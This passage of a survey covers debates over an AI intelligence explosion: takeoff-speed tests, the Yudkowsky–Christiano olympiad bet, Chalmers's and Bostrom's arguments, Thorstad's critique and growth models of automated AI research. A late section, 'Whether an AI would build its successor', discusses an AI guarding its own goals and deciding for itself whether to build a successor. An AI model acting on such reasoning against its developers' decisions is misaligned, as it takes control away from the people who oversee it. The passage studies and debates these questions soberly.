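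Christiano also proposed a test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, around six times the recent rate. He expected AI that could produce growth of 50 per cent a year to arrive years, not months, before AI that could produce 100 per cent.

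A takeoff that is slow by this test would still be very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which AI can replace people completely and AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
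| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so the economy passes the test for a slow takeoff. Yet growth looks normal until about three years before output reaches four times its starting level. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, because the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only 12.5 and the economy had grown by about 12 per cent in the previous four years.

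*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a later model, compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In the model, AI goes from a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Continuous progress would therefore give people some warning, but perhaps too little for governments to pass laws or for researchers to fix a serious flaw.

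### Jumps in the past

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled before it had completed a doubling over a period four times as long. One possible case is the beginning of farming, around 9000 BCE, but estimates of output for that time are close to guesswork. The period from 1300 to 1600 nearly qualifies. Output doubled in those 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery. By this measure, a fast takeoff would have hardly any precedent in recorded history.

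Individual technologies have jumped more often. AI Impacts examined almost forty trends in a larger study completed in 2020, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that each clearly brought, all at once, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first Atlantic telegraph cable in 1858, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new kind of superconductor in 1987. The group had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

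The study partly supports Christiano, since most progress was gradual even in these trends. Yudkowsky's argument needs only one large jump, and nuclear weapons show that a new physical process can produce one. But the jumps gave less lasting advantage than a single-winner takeoff requires. The *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it, lost money for its owners, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Unlike a bomb, however, an AI might extend its lead by working on its own successor.

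### The 2021 exchange and the olympiad forecast

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff Speeds* in a long online conversation. Christiano put the probability of a takeoff that was slow by his test at about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky thought that economic growth was the wrong measure. He argued that for output to double over four years, companies would have to use AI across the economy well before it became superhuman, and laws, habits and slow construction could prevent that. A system might then become dangerously powerful while output was still growing normally.

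Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term event on which they disagreed, but eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 and a 4 per cent chance that it would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given at least 16 per cent for gold. In late 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus also put the chance of gold at about 8 per cent, with a median date of 2039.

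In July 2024 systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver standard, one point short of gold. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, they solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 points out of 42 within the contest's time limit, enough for gold. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, the hardest. The 2024 systems had solved that year's sixth problem, but under Christiano's rule the hardest was the third, which they had not solved. The event to which he had given a 4 per cent chance therefore did not happen.

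*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano as saying he had used the definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier call to build an AI that could win gold at the olympiad. The challenge's rules required a publicly released program and proofs that a computer could check. The 2025 models met neither condition, so a strict reader could dispute the bet, but Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly closer to what happened.

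Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16 per cent chance of winning gold, and Christiano had given it 8 per cent. When an AI won, Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8), or one bit, on Christiano. If none had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on questions of this kind. But both had thought gold unlikely, and the step from silver to gold in a year looks like rapid continuous progress. The result is stronger evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about whether it will arrive suddenly. Christiano had written beforehand that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent.

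### What progress since 2020 says for each side

Language models have made Hanson look right about the importance of content. Much of their ability comes from text written by millions of people, and the companies that build them have not been able to keep their methods secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, including its weights.

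Hanson was less right about architecture. The transformer, a fairly simple network design that Google researchers published in 2017, worked for translation, programming and mathematics alike. Cyc, whose knowledge people entered by hand, contributed little. Yudkowsky had expected one general system to acquire many skills, and in 2021 he said that deep learning had generalised faster and earlier than he had suggested to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality might be more extreme than his arguments.

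He was wrong about the source of progress. In 2013 he called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by plotting computing power, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware. Since 2020 companies have improved their models largely by training them with far more computing power, which several of them can afford. AI has also helped its own developers for years without either stalling or improving explosively, so the range between those outcomes seems wider than he thought. But people still do part of the work, so this is only weak evidence about what an AI could do alone.

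Christiano's account of the technology has held up best. Mediocre systems came before good ones, earned money and attracted enormous investment, as he had argued they would. But world output, which his economic test measures, still grows by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly 23 years. If AI became able to double output in a single year by the end of 2030, the economy would have to start growing at about 19 per cent a year almost immediately to pass the test first. Faster technological progress leaves less time for its effects to appear in economic output, so a takeoff that looks gradual to AI researchers could still be fast by Christiano's definition.

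## The philosophical argument and its critics, 2010–2025

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would overtake people, while David Chalmers asked whether it would ever get far beyond them. Academics had largely ignored Good's paper, and most later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. In 2010 Chalmers set out the argument for a singularity as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The debate that followed mostly concerns whether a machine can design another that is better at designing machines, and whether the gains can continue. It bears less on how quickly each round of improvement would follow the last, and hardly at all on whether software would be the first to surpass human intelligence.

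### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as the average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is his name for superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
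4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Every line of the argument assumes that no defeater intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost true by definition.

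Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that people will eventually be able to copy the brain. The philosopher John Searle had argued that such a copy might have no mind. Chalmers replied that his own argument concerns only behaviour, and that a machine which merely acted superintelligent would transform the world just as much. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

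Carl Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it lives on such a planet, so its appearance on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers accepted that the argument from evolution should play only a secondary role.

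The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level minds but offers no obvious way to create better ones. Copying brains more accurately would also stop at the human level, though the copies could help to find another method. Programs and learning procedures, by contrast, nearly always leave room for improvement. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing it from scratch. He thought machine learning or artificial evolution more promising, and he was right about machine learning.

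The third premise is Good's inference with the missing assumption added. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its makers, it can therefore design a machine at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Repeating this step makes the second machine at least δ² times as intelligent as the original makers, the third δ³ times, and the nth δⁿ times.

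If each round adds 10 per cent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 rounds, so the thesis needs to hold only for a limited number of rounds and one suitable kind of system. Chalmers added that the series could in principle start below human level, with a system poor at most things but able to improve itself. This is the seed AI case, but the only designed example he could offer was the Gödel machine, which nobody had implemented.

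### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious difficulty of this kind. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even after the gains compound, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations follow.

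Any series in which each gain is a fixed fraction of the last converges in the same way. But the limit depends heavily on the fraction, as the table shows for a first gain of 10 per cent.

| Each gain as a share of the last | First three gains | Final level, if the makers score 1 | Rounds to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | Never |
| 90% | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 | Never |
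| 99% | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | About 17,000 | 65 |
| 100% | 10%, 10%, 10% | No limit | 49 |

If each round's gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, the series still converges, but at a level far beyond anything people would call superintelligence. To rule out an intelligence explosion, a critic therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly, not just that they diminish.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who wrote one of the commentaries, objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every step to be at least as large as δ. This is correct, but the objection then applies to the claim that there will always be another step of that size. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument's prospects might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

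Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. The most careful criticism of this argument is in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad objects that the argument relies on one case from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy discoveries. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines could not design anything themselves. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis possible but unsupported.

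A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion, so a skill that applies to itself need not grow without limit. Chalmers suggested that the capacity of the brain may limit how much better a pupil can become. If so, the parody does not refute Good, because a machine can replace its own equivalent of the brain.

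### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sorted the ways the argument could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles prevent the improvement itself from continuing. One is diminishing returns. Others are that people might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or might be just too unintelligent to start the process. Like Yudkowsky, he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if people were already near the limit. Against the possibility that people can't start the process, he pointed to the progress they have already made in programming and in simulating physical systems.

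A process of small improvements can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. Chalmers thought a designer could escape by "hill-leaping", seeing a better design some distance away and going straight to it. Yudkowsky had similarly expected programmers to make coordinated changes that evolution could not.

Correlation obstacles arise if improving one ability does not also improve other important abilities. Machines might become enormously good at programming, for example, without getting much better at science, war or making peace.

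The remaining obstacles prevent anyone from using an existing ability. They include disasters, shortages of energy or money, and deliberate refusal. Chalmers considered refusal the most likely of all the obstacles. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build the technology first.

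Chalmers argued that even if AI designs could not be improved beyond a level just above the human one, speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. In his terms this would be a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, though the two might look the same to the rest of the world.

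### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists his three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

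Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out the case of constant recalcitrance. Let I be the system's intelligence, α the share of it that goes into self-improvement, β the effort of outside researchers and k the recalcitrance. Then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)·exp(αt/k) − β/α

This is exponential growth, which Benthall called an intelligence explosion. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, disputes that use of "explosion". A savings account at 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, and computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. Whether exponential growth is an explosion depends on its rate and how long it lasts.

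Bostrom went further and let recalcitrance fall as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Let c be the constant effort from outside, measured so that the system's own effort equals I. Then

dI/dt = I(c + I)

Suppose outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and start the clock when the system contributes as much as its makers, so that I = c. With t in months, the solution is

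I(t)/c = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level late in the eighteenth month, and becomes infinite at the end of that month. Outside effort alone would only have doubled it by then.

Benthall complained that Bostrom never considered recalcitrance that rises with intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added effort and difficulty cancel out, and growth is only linear. The next table leaves out the outside researchers and starts every case at I = 1, with an initial growth rate of one unit a year.

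| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | Infinite after one year | Just under 1 year |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = √I | Quadratic | 61 years |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | Linear | 999 years |

All four systems are equally impressive on the first day. Nearly everything depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the formula does not specify.

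Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first copy of a human brain in a computer might be easy to simplify. A machine that could read might quickly absorb the Library of Congress, or its owners might buy it more hardware. A system might lack only one last insight, or its general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad accepts that the first three could happen but sees no reason why they would carry a system all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the other two merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

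Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 6* added that developers would probably have used up such easy gains before reaching the human level. One asked why a machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. This has largely proved true of language models, which companies trained on much of the web when the models were still far less capable than people.

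### How bold the claim is

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis, and thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial". The first is that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. If intelligence grew at 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Advocates usually expect even faster growth, continuing until machines exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed mice.

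Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Bostrom's takeoff of minutes to days would have no precedent. Chalmers allows decades for each of two steps, and a hundredfold increase over fifty years requires steady growth of just under 10 per cent a year, with no acceleration. Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade, which adds only 90 points in 300 years.

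The earlier accelerations in world output also make the claim somewhat less strange than Thorstad suggests. Even a fairly low probability may be enough to act on. Chalmers thought that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The second doubt is that research slows down because the easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more time. Thorstad cites drug research, which produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

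The best evidence comes from economists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers would produce constant exponential growth. They tested this prediction for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy.

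| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of transistors on a chip | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% |
| Reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| Individual American firms | About 10%, with a fall at more than 85% of firms |
| American economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Chip density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved about every ten years. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. These economy-wide figures are rough because the measure of research includes spending on books, music and films. The journal version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), kept the main conclusion.

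These results confirm Hanson's impression from 1998 that chip development needed ever more people to maintain the same pace. They also undermine Solomonoff's assumption that doubling the research community doubles the rate of progress indefinitely. But Bloom and colleagues count each idea as a percentage improvement, so going from one million transistors on a chip to two million counts as the same number of ideas as going from one thousand to two thousand. They say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

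An explosion remains possible even when ideas get harder to find in this sense, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of researchers. A standard growth model says

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here δ is simply a constant for how productive a researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Now suppose the researchers are AI programs and A is their efficiency. If each program needs half the computing power, twice as many can run on the same computers, so L rises in proportion to A, and

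dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which produces what economists call hyperbolic growth and leads to a finite-time singularity, as in Moravec's equation. Adding researchers can therefore more than offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

The figures of Bloom and colleagues allow a rough check. While a technology grows at a steady rate, the model makes β/λ equal to the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips this is about 6.8/35, or 0.19, which is far below 1. If AI could do all the work of improving chips, and the number of AI researchers rose with chip density, these returns would be enough for hyperbolic growth. For the American economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, much faster than productivity, so the ratio is above 1 and the growth would fade. Economists have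 since tried to estimate the ratio for AI research itself.

The chip figures also bear on Bostrom's model. Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad fairly objects that effort rose 18-fold, but chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same four decades. The effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence does not rise in proportion, is a more serious problem for the model.

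### Bottlenecks and the limits of self-modification

The third doubt is that a single hard-to-improve part can limit the whole system, as in Yudkowsky's example of faster recall. Thorstad notes that if a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest speeds up. Better hardware also requires mines, power stations and factories, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

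This objection is strong against a takeoff within days but weaker against one that takes years, because a designer can work on the bottleneck or find a method that avoids it. Researchers can improve software without waiting for factories, but they still have to run experiments on a limited number of chips.

Benthall argued that software has bottlenecks of its own. He assumed that becoming more intelligent includes becoming better at prediction, and described an ideal predictor that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Such a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it can get better data, which requires contact with the outside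 world. Benthall concluded that a program could not become much more intelligent only by rewriting itself.

The argument applies directly to seed AI, and it is true that rewriting code creates no new information about the world. But the argument does not show how far present systems are from the limits. Exact calculation by Bayes' rule is impossibly slow for most real problems, so there may be enormous room for better approximations. In some fields a program can also produce its own data. AlphaGo Zero did so by playing against itself, and a mathematical program can check its own proofs. The argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where even a very intelligent system would have to wait for the results of trials.

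### Physical limits

Thorstad's fourth reason for doubt is that growth in nature stops when it runs out of resources or reaches a physical limit. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more densely takes more power than engineers can safely put through a chip, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to run into similar obstacles eventually, and growth to slow while people look for ways around them.

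Everyone in the debate accepts that intelligence has limits. Chalmers argued that human thought is probably nowhere near them, and that available energy should be enough for many generations of AI+. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. This does not show that engineers can find such efficient designs or build them with silicon chips.

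Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and other programs for that chip might far outperform even the best possible neural network. Growth might also stall below all of these ceilings because of some weakness in the first system. Physical limits therefore guarantee that an explosion ends, but it could end just above the human level or far beyond it.

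### Linear performance from exponential computing power

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. In each, performance rose only linearly while the computing power applied grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

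For chess and Go, the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Both games use Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, 800 means 100 to 1, and 1,200 means 1,000 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Its share of the game points against a fixed opponent rises from 50 per cent to 91, 99 and 99.9, so by that measure its progress appears to be levelling off.

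Thorstad anticipated that advocates might dislike his measures and invited them to supply others that rise exponentially. Ord mentions one from the research group METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For computer work, this length has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster.

Neither Elo ratings nor a different scale proves whether an explosion is coming. Chalmers had noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore limited the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence. A prediction that a quantity will become infinite on some date depends less on the scale, because the quantity's logarithm would become infinite on the same date.

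The most useful measure would be how much AI research a system can do, but none of Thorstad's five examples measures that. Ord's point about Elo ratings does not apply to Thorstad's evidence from protein folding and weather forecasting. That evidence gives some reason to expect that buying more computers will bring smaller and smaller benefits, but it is less informative about better algorithms, which can improve performance on existing computers.

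### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

All these equations treat intelligence as one number that can go up, an idea the computer scientist Nick Szabo rejected. He observed that computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, from arithmetic to accounting to typesetting, and that each had its own period of rapid growth. A modern economy rewards specialisation, so he expected specialised machines to outcompete any general intelligence. He also doubted that programs could evolve better versions of themselves, because nobody can tell how well a new version will learn without running it.

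His prediction about the market has not held up well, because general language models now often do better than the specialised programs they replaced. His point about testing is stronger, since testing limits how short a round can be.

Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need general intelligence, only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other important abilities will also grow if they are correlated with it, even weakly. Suppose a system must become a thousand times better at programming to become a hundred times better at science. If programming ability grows by 10 per cent a round, this takes 73 rounds, compared with 49 if science improved as fast as programming. A highly specialised machine could therefore start an explosion if its speciality were AI research. Chalmers called it an open question whether other abilities would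 follow, which is the correlation obstacle again.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so explosive growth in it would still matter enormously.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes another version of the objection. He argues that intelligence develops through a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in what civilisation has accumulated. A person who grew up without culture would achieve very little, however good their brain. On this view, improving one machine's "brain" would soon stop helping unless its surroundings improved as well.

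Chalmers had answered similar objections in 2012, arguing that if a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can give an AI a robot body, place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment. Language models have since learned a great deal of human culture from text, and thousands of copies can work together. The objection therefore does not rule out an explosion, though it makes a lone program rewriting itself a less plausible cause. It also suggests that progress may depend on experiments and institutions that change more slowly than code.

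### Whether an AI would build its successor

An AI that could design a more intelligent successor might decide not to. Chalmers suggested that people might design it to be unwilling, or that it might be intelligent enough to see that a successor was against its interests. The legal scholar Peter Salib has developed the second possibility, arguing that people worry they cannot guarantee the goals of a more capable AI, and that an AI would have the same reason to worry about its successor. An AI that could not solve this problem might defeat its own goals by creating a successor.

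The objection uses Yudkowsky's comparison with Gandhi to argue against the intelligence explosion. An AI that wants to keep its goals should refuse any change that puts them at risk. The result Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derived from Löb's theorem suggests that an AI may indeed struggle to trust its successors.

Yet an AI might build a successor without being certain that it would share its goals. Suppose the AI can achieve 1 unit of what it wants by itself, while a successor would achieve 10 if it had the same goals and nothing if it did not. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above 10 per cent. If the AI could already achieve 9 units alone, the chance would have to exceed 90 per cent. An ambitious but weak AI would therefore often take the risk, while one that could already achieve most of what it wants would not.

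Some improvements carry less risk to an AI's goals than others. An AI could run on faster chips or make more copies of itself without redesigning its mind. It might also become better than people at checking a successor's goals, but this would not help if checking gets harder as successors become more intelligent.

Advocates can answer that one willing AI is enough. Chalmers agreed that a singularity might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create more intelligent machines, but AIs without that desire might prevent it if they came first. Rivalry could still lead a reluctant AI to build a superintelligence, because refusing would do little for its safety if it expected somebody else to build one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny" to prevent anyone from going further until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that it would work, since a nanny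 is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, and somebody would probably have a more intelligent AI by the time the nanny was ready.

The objection also assumes that the AI has lasting goals of its own and decides what to build. Today's systems help develop their successors because companies train them to do useful work and assign them the task. As long as that remains true, the decision to continue belongs mainly to people.

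## Growth models of AI that does AI research, 2017–2026

The seed AI described in 2001 was a single program that edited its own code. Since 2017, much of the technical work on the intelligence explosion has come from economists and forecasters who model AI systems gradually taking over the tasks of an AI company's research staff. In these models, the results of the research go into a new system that does the next round better. The old system doesn't have to be rewritten, and people can stay involved for as long as some tasks need them.

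This made the argument easier to test, because economists had decades of data on how much research it takes to improve a technology. The models mainly concern whether the gains can continue and how quickly each round of improvement follows the last. Most assume that machines will match human researchers. Many also hold the number of chips fixed to test whether better software alone would be enough. Researchers call that scenario a software intelligence explosion, the closest modern equivalent of what Singularitarians expected from a seed AI.

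### Automation and the tasks left to people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that when an industry improves quickly, as farming did, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while slowly improving industries take up a growing share. Growth may therefore depend less on what people are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

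The same thing can happen inside research, which consists of many tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and judging the results. How much the slow tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, the measure that Nordhaus applied to labour and computers. Suppose machines do a share *a* of the tasks, and their labour is so cheap that it is practically unlimited. For σ below 1, L researchers can then achieve at most as much as

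L/(1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

researchers could without machines. The table shows how many times more research this allows.

| Share of tasks automated | Tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | Tasks partly replace each other (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The middle column corresponds to Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. In both columns, the limit disappears only when machines do everything.

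In Aghion and colleagues' model, if machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, progress speeds up for a while but usually returns to its old long-run rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a higher rate, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ = 0.5, automating 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as having 10 per cent more researchers every year, and growth remains exponential rather than explosive.

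By contrast, full automation of goods production makes growth rates rise forever if technology keeps improving, though they stay finite at every date. If machines do all the research, output can reach infinity in a finite time, provided that a fixed amount of research yields more when there are more ideas to build on.

Partial automation can be enough for a singularity when tasks replace each other slightly more easily, with an elasticity of exactly 1. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and a finite-time singularity follows if doubling the stock of ideas raises output by more than about 41 per cent. Charles Jones notes on his copy of the chapter that the last step of the proof was wrong, and credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof. The result stands, but partial automation does not produce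 a singularity at the low elasticities that the three economists considered more natural.

They also listed obstacles that would remain after full automation. One is that good ideas may run out. Human scientists must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI that could absorb all of that knowledge would escape this burden, but it would face the same shortage of undiscovered ideas. AI, they wrote, "would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws are another obstacle. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly and are approaching a limit set by thermodynamics. An economy that needs both will grow at a pace set largely by how fast power plants improve.

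Economists still disagree about how much the tasks left to humans would slow growth. According to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that these "weak links" slow growth even when AI automates both production and research. Davidson and three co-authors reply that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement depends on what drives automation. Aghion and colleagues assume a pace of automation that AI progress doesn't affect, but if better AI also speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks, those tasks may shrink quickly enough to stop limiting growth.

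### The standard model

Most later work uses the growth equation introduced earlier,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is now the quality of AI software, usually measured by how much work it can do on a given amount of computing power. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the research labour L rises in proportion to A, so

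growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, and an explosion requires r above 1. r is the inverse of the ratio calculated for chips from Bloom and colleagues' figures. At steady rates of growth, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, r is 2.

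Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either shows whether growth accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

Take a system whose quality starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, which means that it would double about every eight months if the rate stayed the same. Let λ − β be 0.5. Then

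dA/dt = A^1.5

A(t) = 1/(1 − t/2)²

growth rate = 1/(1 − t/2)

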